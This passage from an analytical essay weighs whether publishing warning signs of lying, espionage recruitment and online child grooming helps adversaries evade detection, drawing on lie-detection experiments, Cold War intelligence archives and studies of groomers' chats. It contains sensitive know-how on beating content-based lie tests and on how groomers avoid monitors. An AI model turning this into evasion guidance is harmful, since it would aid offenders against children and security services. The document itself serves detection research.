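Honts and colleagues' own figures show that this inference is weak. About 90% of the guilty people in their experiment tried countermeasures, compared with 46% of the innocent, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 2 even for an examiner who could see every attempt. An attempt at evasion was about as informative as an adult doing activities alone with a child was in the grooming survey by Jeglic, Winters and Johnson.

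Three instructors from the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute rated every chart for signs of countermeasures. They detected almost none of the countermeasures people had used, and their ratings had no relation to what people had done. They also hardly agreed with one another. Of their 44 judgements that someone had used countermeasures, nearly half concerned innocent people. An additional sensor did better in an experiment described in the Office of Technology Assessment's chapter, where a recording of muscle activity revealed 80% of the trained countermeasure users, whom examiners working without it had missed. To catch evasion, a monitor may need a source of information that the adversary isn't already managing.

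### Telling liars how truthful people talk

The polygraph measures reactions that people can barely control. Words are much easier to change, and with words, information has made a bigger difference.

Psychologists first developed Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) to judge whether children's testimony about sexual abuse was true. It uses 19 criteria that are supposed to be met more often in accounts of real memories than in invented ones, such as reported conversation, unusual details and admissions of forgetting something. A rater looks for each one in a transcript, and a higher total suggests that the account is true.

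In *The effect of informing liars about Criteria-Based Content Analysis* (2000), Vrij, Kneller and Mann tested what happens when liars know what the examiner looks for. They divided 45 people at random into three groups. One group watched a video of an event and described it truthfully. The other two read a guide to the video's content and pretended to have seen it, and one of those groups was also taught about Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) beforehand. The informed liars had CBCA scores about as high as the truth-tellers' and significantly higher than the uninformed liars'. A statistical analysis of the scores did not distinguish informed liars from truth-tellers, and a British CBCA expert judged most of the informed liars to be truthful.

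Here, unlike in Rovner's experiment, learning the criteria was enough, probably because people can control what they say more easily than the bodily responses a polygraph measures, such as sweating. A liar who learns that quoted speech counts in his favour can add some. Most entries on lists of spying and grooming signs are things people choose to do or say, so the experiments on statements are a better guide to those lists than the polygraph experiments are. Dropping a warning sign may even be easier than faking a sign of truth, because the adversary only has to leave something out.

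*Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, by Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that complicates this result. It involved 180 people, from children of six to undergraduates. Some played Connect 4 with an experimenter while a visitor came in and wiped a blackboard. The others had to pretend that this had happened. Everyone was told that a detailed story would be more convincing. About half also spent less than ten minutes learning some of the CBCA criteria and rehearsing their story, and the experimenter prompted them when they left something out.

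Among people who heard only the general tip, truth-tellers averaged 6.5 on the CBCA scale and liars 5.8. Among those who learned the criteria, the gap was no longer significant. But a direct test of whether coaching had changed the size of the gap was also not significant, so the experiment is weaker evidence that coaching defeats the method than the first comparison suggests. Coaching clearly raised scores overall, except among the six- to eight-year-olds, who learned only three of the criteria. The same team's earlier *Will the truth come out?* (2002) also found that liars who knew about CBCA scored higher than liars who did not.

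### A second list that nobody taught

Vrij and colleagues also scored the blackboard stories with Reality Monitoring, a method they had not taught to anyone. Scorers count details of sights, sounds, places and times, which should be more common in real memories, and treat passages of reasoning as a sign of invention. If learning one list only helps people against that list, their Reality Monitoring scores should not change.

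Here are the average scores, out of 5:

| | Truth-tellers | Liars | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tip only | 3.95 | 2.65 | 1.30 |
| Taught the CBCA criteria | 3.60 | 2.95 | 0.65 |

The untaught list still separated the two groups, but coaching on the other list halved the gap, and this time the change was significant. Detail raises the score on both lists, so liars who learned one improved on both. An organisation that publishes one list of warning signs and keeps another private would get less protection than it expects if the private list measures much the same conduct.

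Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the truth-tellers, whose scores fell after coaching. Rovner's innocent men also looked more suspicious after practice. Both tests became less accurate partly because preparation changed how honest people behaved. An organisation that trains all its staff in warning signs could have a similar problem if innocent people start to monitor themselves.

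CBCA was also a weak test of people who hadn't learned to beat it. Among those given only the general tip, its scores correctly sorted liars from truth-tellers 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reality Monitoring was right 74% of the time. People who were socially confident and good at managing the impression they make scored higher on CBCA, mostly when they were lying. This makes CBCA awkward to use against recruiters and groomers, whose methods depend on charm.

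### When telling everyone helps the examiner

The verifiability approach is a lie-detection test that works better when the examiner announces what he is looking for. It counts details that someone could check, such as a meeting with a named person or a payment by card. In a 2014 experiment, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher told participants that an investigator would look for such details in their statements. *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) reports that truth-tellers who had this warning gave many more checkable details than liars did.

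The warning helps because it prompts honest people to add checkable details, such as whom they had lunch with. They usually have plenty of these but leave them out unless told that such details matter. A liar who hears the same warning must either invent checkable details and risk exposure when somebody checks, or stay vague and stand out more from the honest people, who are now being specific. The lender in Ghalme and colleagues' study of secret credit rules benefited from publishing its rule for a related reason, because creditworthy applicants who knew the rule could show that they met it.

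Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, confirm that truth-tellers give more checkable detail on average. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) combined 28 comparisons and found a difference of 0.49 standard deviations (plausible range 0.25 to 0.74). Palena, Caso and colleagues, in *The Verifiability Approach*, pooled 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants and found a difference of 0.42. The size of the difference in their analysis depended on whether the experimenters had told people about the check.

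These differences are too small to settle a case. If the amount of checkable detail follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a difference of 0.49 means that the best cut-off sorts about 60% of statements correctly. Liars' statements fall below that cut-off about 1.5 times as often as truth-tellers' do. A sign that weak is almost useless on its own when offenders are rare.

The approach also needs somebody to ask questions and an honest person with a reason to answer fully. Security interviews and suspicious job offers provide both. One of the Coast Guard's warning signs is a company with few verifiable details. By the logic of the experiments, a target who tells the supposed recruiter that she will check his details should learn more than one who checks quietly, because a genuine recruiter can easily supply them. The approach doesn't help software that silently reads children's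 chats, because ordinary users aren't trying to convince it of anything. The warning must also be credible, because a liar can safely invent details if he is sure that nobody will check them.

### Small prizes and interested researchers

Nobody in these experiments had much to lose. Rovner's volunteers could win $10, and Honts, Amato and Gordon offered $1 for passing on top of an hourly wage. Vrij and colleagues promised their undergraduates £5 and paid every one of them. A writer in The Psychologist complained that the evidence on lying in general comes almost entirely from Western students telling lies that matter little. That criticism applies less well to the two American experiments that recruited through newspapers, but they too used people willing to play a thief for a few dollars. Four of Rovner's recruits refused because they objected to stealing, and another confessed to the examiner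 before the test began.

It is unclear whether higher stakes would help or hurt an informed liar. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter reports the psychologist David Raskin's argument that the 25% of guilty men who escaped detection after practice should count as an upper limit, because real suspects care more about the outcome and would presumably react more strongly. The chapter's counterargument is that people who care more might also practise more. This seems the better guide to espionage, where a trained agent can have months to prepare rather than a volunteer's 40 minutes. Raskin's argument may hold for an ordinary suspect who has read a web page the night before the test.

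Critics also doubt that the polygraph works well enough for beating it to mean much. In *On the Fallibility of Lie Detection*, Kleinmuntz and Szucko argue that lying produces no distinctive physical reaction and that the test wrongly labels many truthful people as deceptive. Published rates can also overstate the test's accuracy. Yankee and Grimsley report that their examiner was right 94% of the time on the first test, but that figure leaves out 21 inconclusive results. With those included, he was right for about 67% of the 72 students. Studies of real cases have the selection effect described earlier, because researchers need independent proof of guilt and are most likely to have it when guilt is obvious. A spy who passed and never confessed would not be counted as an error in these studies.

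The polygraph may be useful partly because it prompts confessions, whether or not it is accurate. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter notes that many suspects confess once an examiner explains the machine or shows them a result, and that the test would prompt fewer confessions if people came to believe it could be beaten. An experiment that counts only passes and failures does not measure this effect. Reading about the test could therefore help a guilty person even if he learns no countermeasure, because he no longer feels obliged to confess.

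Several of the researchers had an interest in the answer. Rovner was a practising polygraph examiner and a member of the American Polygraph Association, whose journal published both his paper and the one by Honts, Amato and Gordon. His finding that practice weakens the test went against that interest, so it is easier to believe than his reassurance about information. Vrij advises police on interviews, testifies as an expert and gives workshops on lie detection, according to the author's note in his book *Detecting Lies and Deceit* (2008). His results on coaching count against CBCA, but he helped to develop the verifiability approach, and he and Nahari co-wrote the meta-analysis by Palena and colleagues. A separate team's meta-analysis found a slightly larger effect, so there is little sign that their involvement inflated the result.

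## Archives and court records: intelligence officers who knew the signs

Intelligence services sometimes find out which signs the other side watches for, and archives and court files show what some of their officers did with that knowledge. These records can't isolate the effect of knowing the signs as an experiment can, but they describe real spies, who had stronger reasons to hide than a volunteer playing for $10.

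### Soviet officers who saluted

In 1961 the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, issued a top secret study of how its officers abroad gave themselves away. The CIA obtained it, adapted it into a secret document of its own, and approved that version for release in 1994. Rogov's *Pitfalls of Civilian Cover* deals with officers who posed as civilians, such as engineers in a trade delegation. The GRU had recently decided to use more of these officers. Western counterintelligence could assume that everyone in a military attaché's office was a spy, but Soviet missions had too many civilians to watch them all.

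Rogov worked partly from Western intelligence documents that the Soviets had obtained. They showed that Western services knew whom GRU officers usually approached (journalists, students, business employees and people in NATO who were short of money) and how a recruitment usually went. The officer began with money or presents, moved on to minor tasks, and ended by asking for classified documents. Double agents who knew this sequence could play along without making the officers suspicious.

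GRU headquarters knew a good deal about what its opponents looked for, but by Rogov's account its officers still kept giving themselves away. Some clicked their heels and saluted while posing as civilians. Some got cars when genuine employees at their level had none. Most worked so few hours at their cover jobs that they were nicknamed "three-hour men", and in the evenings they were out in town while their colleagues stayed at home.

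How much this counts against the value of knowing the signs depends on which officers knew them. Rogov doesn't say when the captured documents arrived or whether officers in the field had read them, and he complained that headquarters briefed people badly before sending them out. The officers clearly did know about a few of the signs. For example, they had repeated orders to stay out of nightclubs, where counterintelligence was especially active, and some kept going. But the study gives no counts. "Some officers" could mean a tenth of the GRU's people abroad or most of them, and Rogov had reason to dwell on the failures because he was demanding better discipline.

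The signs also persisted for different reasons. An officer could stop saluting without losing anything, but he might not notice a habit that the army had drilled into him for years. He could not change his leave or promotions, which headquarters controlled. GRU officers got leave every two years, while people who really held the jobs they used as cover got it every year. Some officers stayed in a post beyond the customary four years without a promotion, and a man might be a chauffeur in one country and a diplomat in the next. According to Rogov's captured documents, NATO services regularly exchanged information of this kind.

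Rogov wanted the officers to behave more like the genuine staff, and the genuine staff to behave more like the officers. The second idea is cleverer because it makes the officers harder to spot without any of them changing what they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GRU officers spend 80% of their evenings in town and other employees 20%. Being out on a given evening then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the mission gets its genuine staff out on 60% of evenings, the ratio falls to 1.3. The heads of the missions usually took no such steps, because they would have had to rearrange everyone's evenings to help another agency, whose officers many of them already resented.

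### Hiding as a sign

One of the GRU's own concealment measures had backfired. Moscow's information offices supplied data on people, and the GRU removed the details of officers it was sending abroad. Foreign services found out about the rule. If they knew a Soviet official was a military man or lived in Moscow, but an information office would give them nothing on him, they could conclude he was probably an intelligence officer. Rogov thought the rule now did more harm than good.

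Suppose a mission has 100 officials, 20 of them from the GRU. The information office has no file on any of the 20 and, through clerical error, no file on four of the other 80. A missing file is then 20 times as common among GRU officers, and an official without one has an 83% chance of being a spy. Rogov suggested leaving some officers' files in place. If the GRU left half of them, a missing file would still be ten times as common among its officers. Removing all 20 officers' files and those of 40 genuine officials would work better, lowering the ratio to about 2.

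That is roughly the ratio in Honts and colleagues' experiment, where many innocent volunteers also tried to beat the polygraph. Ordinary Muscovites, by contrast, presumably had no reason to disappear from a directory, so Western services learned a great deal when someone did. How well hiding a sign works depends on how many innocent people would look the same afterwards.

### The American staff register

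The CIA had similar trouble. In *How to Spot a Spook* (1974), the American writer John Marks explained how to pick out CIA officers posing as diplomats in US embassies. The magazine that published the article wanted the CIA to give up covert operations and hoped exposing its people would help.

Some of Marks's signs came from daily life in an embassy. CIA officers had separate offices, often behind a coded lock. They ate lunch together and had a different health insurance plan from the diplomats. They also left their radios on all the time, because the CIA had taught them that background noise interferes with hidden microphones, and this precaution too had become a sign.

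Marks got his best results from two books that the State Department published. The *Foreign Service List* gave the rank and job of everyone at each embassy, and the *Biographic Register* summarised their careers. The department insisted that only its own career diplomats could be Foreign Service Officers, so CIA officers had to be listed as Reserve or Staff officers. A reader could pick out the Reserve and Staff officers in political jobs, which genuine Reserve officers almost never got, and look them up in the register. A gap in the career was suspicious, and a spell as an "analyst" for the Army, Navy or Air Force was close to proof. Marks reports that a search of hundreds of names found no genuine State Department employee who had held such a job.

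Marks allowed for innocent exceptions. David Bruce, who headed the American mission in Peking, was a Reserve officer because he was a political appointee, and his career record had no gaps. The method led Marks to a CIA officer in Peking, and a State Department official confirmed to him that the government had decided to send one. Marks reports no other such check, so nobody can tell how many genuine diplomats the method would have mislabelled.

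The mistakes were probably few, because the base rate was high. According to Marks, more than a quarter of the 5,435 people who supposedly worked for the State Department overseas were really with the CIA. The odds before looking at any sign were therefore about 1 to 3. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises those odds to 20 to 3, so a reader who relies on it is right 87% of the time. In the grooming example, a sign of the same strength was right once in 500 alerts. The CIA could hide its officers much better in Germany and Japan, where it put most of them among the many American troops.

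### Who would have to pay for the disguise

The CIA had known about the register for years. In the Washington Monthly in April 1976, James Fallows quoted Ray Cline, a former CIA official, who said the agency had asked the State Department, he believed in 1968, to stop publishing the book or at least classify it. The department refused. Cline later moved to the State Department to run its intelligence bureau and tried again, but he couldn't persuade his new colleagues or get the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to fight for the change. The department was still publishing the register when Fallows wrote his article, after the murder of Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens.

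Cline's explanation was that diplomats liked having it. They used it to see who had been promoted or posted to Paris, and to judge how much respect a visitor deserved. The CIA would have preferred to give its officers full diplomatic rank, but the diplomats didn't want spies among them. Fallows quotes nobody from the department defending the decision, so the official reasons may have been different.

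In the game that Hardt and colleagues analysed, the person who gives something up to change his features also gets the benefit. Here the State Department would have given up its register and the CIA would have got the benefit. Ending publication would have cost almost no money, but the only people who could do it had no reason to.

The CIA could have moved more officers out of the embassies and posed them as businessmen, missionaries or journalists. These officers would have avoided nearly every sign on Marks's list, but Marks reports that the CIA had learned how much harder and more expensive this was. An officer in a private job lost much of his usefulness because he didn't automatically meet foreign officials and had no direct access to the CIA's communications in the embassy. He was also subject to local law and paid local taxes.

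The KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service, had meanwhile built its own list, which the historian Jonathan Haslam describes in Salon's *How to explain the KGB’s amazing success identifying CIA agents*. From the late 1950s, the KGB officer Yuri Totrov looked for patterns in how the CIA posted its people, first in Thailand and Japan and later in the archives of the KGB and its allies. He found 26 indicators that were the same everywhere, along with minor ones that varied by place, and used them to fill volumes the size of telephone books with names.

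Many of his indicators came from the terms on which the CIA hired people. Its officers started on higher pay than diplomats, could join at a later age, and didn't have to attend the diplomats' three-month course. Others closely match what Rogov said about the GRU:

| Sign | GRU officers | CIA officers |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Took over a predecessor's job and house | Took over a predecessor's post, and often his apartment and make of car |
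| Career record | Overdue promotions, or a jump from chauffeur to diplomat | Gaps in the published biography, or a spell as a military "analyst" |
| Terms of employment | Leave every two years instead of annually | Higher starting pay and different health insurance |
| Working day | Few hours in the cover job, evenings in town | Out on the streets during working hours |

Haslam blames bureaucratic habit and poor relations between the State Department and the CIA, whose personnel office filled overseas posts with as little effort as possible. That fits the dispute over the register. But Totrov's success is weaker evidence that people keep showing signs they know about, because the CIA may not have known what he was looking for. Some of its officers were convinced that a Soviet mole was giving away the names. Haslam also doesn't say how many genuine diplomats ended up in Totrov's volumes by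 mistake.

### Soviet illegals: signs or betrayal?

An intelligence service whose officers keep getting caught in one country can send them to another. Criminologists call this displacement. Riehle (2026), in *The Soviet intelligence illegals program in the face of counterintelligence pressure*, looked for displacement among Soviet "illegals", spies who lived abroad, usually under false identities, with no visible link to the Soviet Union. He traced 62 illegals whom the KGB or GRU sent, or meant to send, to the United States and Canada between the Second World War and the end of the Soviet Union.

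Few of the illegals Riehle found had trained after the 1960s. The KGB kept sending illegals elsewhere, more than 75 to other countries in the 1970s and 30 more in the 1980s. In some cases Riehle can show that the destination changed. In 1954 the KGB told two illegals in Argentina to apply for American passports. It sent them to France instead after learning that the FBI had the fingerprints of one of them, who had earlier called at US ports as an intelligence officer on a merchant ship. After the Soviet authorities arrested Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU officer who had been spying for the West, the GRU cancelled one illegal's long-term posting to Canada and gave him short assignments abroad.

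In 1965 and 1966 the FBI started three searches based on what it had learned about how illegals travelled and got their money. One went through immigration records on punch cards. Another looked for people in the United States who received money from Swiss banks, as four earlier illegals had. The third looked for Europeans who had emigrated to Canada and then obtained a US visa there. By 1970 none of the searches had identified an illegal. If indicators had driven the illegals away, one would expect the FBI to have been catching people with them.

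Riehle suggests that there may not have been many illegals left to find. This is only partly convincing, because his own case histories place at least five KGB illegals in the United States at some point between 1966 and 1970. One couple arrived in 1963 and became citizens in 1970. According to the KGB's files, their application went smoothly because the husband belonged to an FBI citizens' volunteer organisation. Dalibar Valoušek, a Czechoslovak border guard posing as a German, emigrated to Canada in 1960 and moved to New York in 1968, which looks very much like the route the third search covered. The FBI didn't approach him until 1977.

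Defectors and double agents did far more damage. Reino Häyhänen, an illegal whom Moscow had recalled over bar brawls and missing funds, walked into the US embassy in Paris in May 1957. A few weeks later the FBI arrested William Fisher, the illegal he had been assisting. Petr Popov, a GRU officer whom the CIA recruited in 1953, exposed a married couple, who vanished after noticing that the FBI was following them. When the KGB officer Anatoliy Golitsyn defected in 1961, the KGB suspended another couple's work merely because he might have known about them.

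The two explanations overlap a little, since informants also taught the FBI what to look for. The FBI based the punch-card search on information from a KGB officer it had recruited. Its one clear success with a pattern was identifying a GRU illegal by analysing airmail entering the country, with help from Kaarlo Tuomi, another illegal already working for it as a double agent. Passport checks also deterred some people, because an illegal can't avoid showing his papers. But nothing in Riehle's account suggests that Moscow knew about the FBI's three searches, so it can hardly have been responding to them.

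American counterintelligence doesn't fully explain why the KGB sent fewer illegals to North America. For years the KGB had recruited from families who had moved to the Soviet Union in the 1930s and could supply native English speakers or genuine Western identities. By 1960 it had nearly run out of them. From 1968 it also assigned dozens of illegals to infiltrate opposition movements inside the Soviet bloc. Both changes would have reduced the number sent to North America even if the FBI had done nothing. The KGB began sending illegals there again in the late 1970s.

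Riehle's numbers also depend on who kept the records. Most of his KGB cases come from Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist who secretly copied the service's files and retired in 1984. His GRU cases come mostly from American and Canadian counterintelligence files, which cover only the illegals those countries learned about. The near disappearance of GRU illegals after the mid-1960s may be partly because the GRU had got better at hiding them. Mitrokhin's notes include successes that no prosecutor would have recorded. The couple whose work the KGB suspended in 1961 had reached the West by posing as refugees in Iran, and the CIA had then hired them both. It is not known whether the Americans ever found out.

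### Warnings about LinkedIn

A recruiter who works through a professional networking site can write to thousands of people without leaving his own country, so he doesn't need a false passport or a job at an embassy. Western governments have been warning about this for nearly a decade.

In late 2017 Germany's domestic intelligence agency announced that China had used fake LinkedIn accounts to approach more than 10,000 people, and published the details of eight accounts. The United States made a similar accusation in August 2018. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs then set out the usual steps, drawing on those cases and on approaches to Finnish academics. A recruiter with a fake profile praises the target's expertise and offers easy money for a short report. The next report has to contain something that isn't publicly available. Later the recruiter asks for confidential documents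 and offers a free trip to China. These steps are almost the same as those in the documents that Rogov had read by 1961.

The warnings became more specific. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center issued a one-page list of six red flags, *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025). They are flattery, unusually high pay, talk of exclusive opportunities, hiring and payment within weeks, a rush to leave the platform for a more secure channel, and requests for harmless reports followed by demands for sensitive ones. In November 2025 the US Army sent a warning about phony recruiters to more than a million people. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint bulletin on the same method, the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. The Chinese embassy in London called it "purely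 false".

The most detailed record of a recruiter at work is the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense* against Jun Wei Yeo, also known as Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean who began working for Chinese intelligence as a doctoral student. In about 2018, on an intelligence officer's instructions, he set up a fake consulting company under the name of a real American firm and advertised jobs. By his own account to investigators, more than 400 people sent résumés, and 90% of them were military or government personnel with security clearances.

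Yeo paid an Army officer at the Pentagon at least $2,000 for a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and a State Department employee $1,000 or $2,000 for one about a cabinet member. He told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia. In November 2019 he flew back to the United States intending to ask the Army officer for classified information, but the authorities stopped him at the airport and arrested him. A court later sentenced him to 14 months in prison. In the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*, an FBI official said the bureau's warning was "not new".

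### What the recruiters kept

Public warnings described Yeo's method before he stopped using it, and recruiters were still using it years later. According to Outlook India's *How China Is Allegedly Using LinkedIn & Others To Recruit Government Insiders*, the 2026 bulletin describes trial reports, payments of up to $1,000 each and growing pressure for non-public information. SlashGear's *The FBI Warns That Chinese Spies Are Using Job Boards Like LinkedIn* adds that the conversation eventually moves to an encrypted app. Recruiters have therefore kept the paid reports and the move to private messaging, but it is harder to say whether they have kept the flattery, because court papers rarely record how a message was worded. Yeo's statement mentions a good rapport but no compliments.

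They had good reasons to keep those two signs. The recruiter gets his information from the reports and also uses them to test whether the target will go further. Moving to private messaging is suspicious in itself, but it hides everything that follows from the platform, which is also why groomers do it. A recruiter could pay less and wait longer, but he would attract fewer people and spend more time on each.

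Sending more messages is much easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recruiter writes to 10,000 people, 100 reply and five hand over something secret. A warning campaign then persuades half of those who would have replied to ignore him. He can get back to five by sending the same message to 20,000 people. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence specialist quoted in The Washington Times (2025), puts the number of Chinese attempts at about 20,000 in Britain, more than 10,000 in Germany and 4,000 in France. American defence contractors alone reported over 26,000 suspicious contacts of all kinds in fiscal 2022, according to Lisenbee's *Covert Connections*.

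Obvious signs may even help the recruiter by putting off people who would have refused him later anyway, though this is a guess. Mass approaches do carry a risk for him, because the target's own security service will probably notice and may send him a double agent, as the FIIA points out. But that risk falls mainly on recruiters like Yeo, who went to prison, because the officers directing the operation are usually in China.

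Those officers did try to hide signs that could have led the FBI to them. They told Yeo not to communicate with them while he was in the United States, and they gave him rules for the few occasions when he might have to. Nothing in the statement suggests that they took similar trouble over the signs that only a target would see, by making his job offers look less like the ones in the warnings.

Targets don't always heed warning signs, either. Yeo's recruit at the State Department wrote a report for him despite worrying that he would lose his pension if his employer found out. Kevin Mallory, the former CIA officer in the Coast Guard's warning, worked out that his new contacts were intelligence officers and spied for them anyway. Both men were short of money. A list of red flags protects people who don't want to become spies, but it can't do much to stop someone who recognises the offer and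 is tempted by it.

The FIIA's researchers thought that revealing the steps was among the best ways to make them ineffective. Recruiters were still following much the same steps in 2026, which suggests that publication did not lead them to change their methods. The warnings may still have protected many of the people who read them. The institute also inferred that the recruitment must be working because it was still going on, but approaches take so little effort that a service could keep making them for years with very little success.

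Recruiters have also changed their methods in other ways. According to an affidavit that the Justice Department cites, the group behind 13 websites that the FBI seized in June 2026 had been creating fake consulting companies since November 2023. The Justice Department also quotes an FBI official who says that these companies used AI-generated content. Other recruiters have tried general job boards and discussion sites. AEI's *China’s LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026) says the method is improving, and a military analyst in the Air Force Test Center's *Foreign intel job scams target current, former DoD employees* calls it more aggressive and refined but not new.

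Most of these changes replace the front but not the request behind it. After Germany published eight fake profiles, those eight were useless, but recruiters only needed to make new ones. Many of the new fronts are also careless. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, found more than 100 websites in one network, which he thinks is probably Chinese. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) reports that some of the sites had awkward English and that one had posted the same copied American newspaper article twice. People working hard to avoid the published signs would presumably have fixed these mistakes first.

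Lesser has no clear indication of how many people the network has fooled. Nextgov/FCW counted at least five American cases in 2025 of people accused of passing secrets to foreign intelligence, compared with one or two in each of the previous three years. The increase could reflect more spying or more prosecution, and some of the conduct dated back to 2022. The selection effect applies here too, because a target might never think to report a recruiter who paid ordinary rates and waited a year before asking for anything improper.

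Approaches often come to light because somebody decided to talk. A former senior State Department official told Nextgov/FCW that, a few weeks before US forces captured Venezuela's president, a firm in the network had offered to pay for an analysis of American plans for the country. The official said, "They knew their target well here."

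## Transcripts, interviews and police data: how groomers avoid notice

Unlike the spies in the archives, groomers have no headquarters that could tell them how the other side works, but some belong to online groups whose members teach one another. Police have obtained messages from these groups, as well as conversations between groomers and children. Researchers have used both to study what groomers know about detection and whether they act on it.

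### What offenders tell one another

*A Discourse Analysis of Clear-Web Paedophile Communities* (Marsh-Rossney, 2024) analyses 97 chat logs supplied by British police, which contain more than 100,000 words of messages between about 1,600 offenders. The men were using ordinary social media, not the dark web, which requires special software. They traded abuse images, discussed crimes and talked about how to avoid getting caught. Marsh-Rossney marked each passage in which someone assessed a risk, and found at least one in 53% of the logs.

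| Risk discussed | Share of chat logs | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Online, to the speaker | 48% | 188 |
| Online, to other offenders | 27% | 123 |
| Offline, to the speaker | 13% | 33 |
| Offline, to other offenders | 8% | 10 |

The second row shows that offenders pass knowledge about detection to one another, so a newcomer can learn it without nearly being caught himself. But this knowledge was mostly about police. Members feared arrest and suspected that officers were monitoring or had infiltrated their groups, and much of their advice concerned abuse images rather than conversations with children. Marsh-Rossney's summary of the risks they raised includes nothing about published lists of grooming signs.

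The men were also less careful than this talk suggests. They exchanged personal details, such as age, location or occupation, in 68% of the logs, more than the share in which they discussed risk. Some of the details may have been false, and Marsh-Rossney could not check them. But some groups admitted only people who revealed something about themselves, so joining them meant taking some risk.

These percentages describe chat logs, not individual men, and they come only from groups whose messages reached the police, so groups with better security are missing. Marsh-Rossney also considered whether the research could serve as a handbook for offenders, and removed search terms and the names of websites and groups.

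### Men who gave it little thought

*Understanding and Deterring Online Child Grooming* (Wefers, Dieseth and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 14 men whom the authorities had detected communicating sexually with minors online. All had sought help from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the British charity that runs Stop It Now, and its staff did the interviews. Most of the men said they had hardly considered the consequences at the time, even when they knew they were breaking the law. Most had hidden or changed details such as their name or age, but they had not made extensive technical efforts to conceal their identity.

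Two of the men described how their caution changed with experience. One had worried at first but became "more relaxed" as time passed and nothing happened. The other noticed that members of a chat group kept disappearing, wondered whether the company had found them out, and changed how he went online. The second man was learning from what happened to other people, but the first had no feedback and took the silence to mean that he was safe. In *Carnival Booth*, a terrorist who passes through the airport without a search learns that the profile did not flag him, whereas a groomer who hears nothing may already have been noticed.

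Police first noticed most of the 14 through a decoy, an officer posing as a child. Knowing the warning signs would have done little to help these groomers avoid notice, because a decoy reads the whole conversation and can recognise a sexual approach without a list. Double agents played roughly the same role in counterintelligence.

The interviews probably understate how much offenders plan. A man in treatment may prefer to describe himself as out of control rather than calculating, especially to staff of the charity helping him. Wefers and colleagues point out that offenders who have not been detected may take more care to avoid detection.

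### Caution that shows

Groomers' efforts to avoid getting caught can expose them. *The Language of Online Child Sexual Groomers* (Kinzel, 2021) compared groomers' words in 622 chat logs from Perverted Justice, a volunteer group whose members posed as children, with those in ordinary online chat. The groomers' distinctive words included "jail", "cop" and "cops". Some men accused the supposed child of working for the police or asked for reassurance that she didn't, and some warned her that they could go to prison. Other distinctive words came from questions about when relatives would be at home.

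Checking the risk of discovery is one of O'Connell's stages of grooming, so these men showed a listed warning sign by taking precautions. The GRU did much the same when it removed its officers' details from Moscow's information offices.

A groomer who knew the list could easily stop asking about the police, because he learns nothing useful from the answer. A decoy will say no, and every man in the archive was talking to a decoy. Questions about relatives are more useful to him. According to WeProtect, an international alliance against online child abuse, groomers are less likely to continue if they believe a parent or guardian is looking after the child. A groomer who doesn't ask has to carry on without knowing. This indicator is therefore fairly hard for him to avoid, though it is weak by itself.

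### No fixed order

Kinzel's transcripts involve decoys, but *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats* uses conversations with real children. Two Australian police organisations supplied the chat logs of 38 men convicted of grooming and procuring a child, all written between 2017 and 2019. Each man had used social media to contact one child aged 13 to 15. The researchers worked out what each message was meant to achieve, which gave them 72 tactics, and sorted these into eight groups they called moves.

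| Move | Share of all moves |
|---|---|
| Expressing a wish for sexual activity | 35% |
| Managing the child's resistance | 15% |
| Finding out about the child | 12% |
| Defining the relationship | 10% |
| Acknowledging wrongdoing | 8% |
| Sending or requesting images | 8% |
| Seeking contact elsewhere or in person | 7% |
| Describing himself | 5% |

The researchers called the order of these moves "haphazard". Many of the men introduced sexual talk early, some in their first contact, and then switched between it and the other moves. Even those who began by asking about the child or the relationship soon brought up sex.

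A monitor that required O'Connell's five stages in strict order would miss those of these men who opened with sexual talk, even though that talk is the clearest evidence it would get. They would have evaded it without knowing it existed. Five stages can come in 120 different orders, and such a monitor recognises only one.

A monitor that counts signs in any order doesn't have this weakness. The researchers also found that certain messages tend to occur close together even when the overall order varies. Messages in which a man managed the child's resistance, perhaps by apologising or checking that she was all right, came directly after sexual ones in 56% of cases and directly before them in another 11%. They suggest that scanning software should look for explicit content close to attempts to soothe or reassure, instead of for isolated words. An offender could drop the reassurance, but he uses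 it to keep an upset child from leaving.

Other researchers still describe stages. *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents*, a review of risk factors and prevention, describes online grooming as generally following stages like those of traditional grooming, with sexual content often introduced gradually. Gupta and colleagues also found more relationship-building than sexual talk in the Perverted Justice conversations they labelled. The setting may explain part of the disagreement. The Perverted Justice conversations were with adult decoys in regional chat rooms, which few children use now, whereas the Australian men could contact a child directly on a phone with a camera.

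The law may explain another part. In some Australian states, a man can be convicted just for asking someone he believes to be a child for a sexual image. Police can therefore build a case quickly against a man who is explicit, but they have little to charge a man with if he is still making friendly talk about school. A sample of convicted men will contain too many who were explicit. The Australian figures show that a monitor can't rely on groomers going through stages, but they don't show how many skip them.

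### Moving to another service

WeProtect says that groomers often move children to private messaging apps or encrypted services because the risk of detection is lower there. Even the company running an encrypted service can't read the messages on it. WeProtect gives no figure for how often groomers move children this way.

The closest figure in the Australian logs for requests to change service is the 7% of moves in which a man sought contact elsewhere. That figure also includes phone calls and attempts to meet, so requests to change service made up less than 7%. But one successful request moves the rest of the conversation, so these requests could occur in a large share of conversations even if they make up a very small share of moves.

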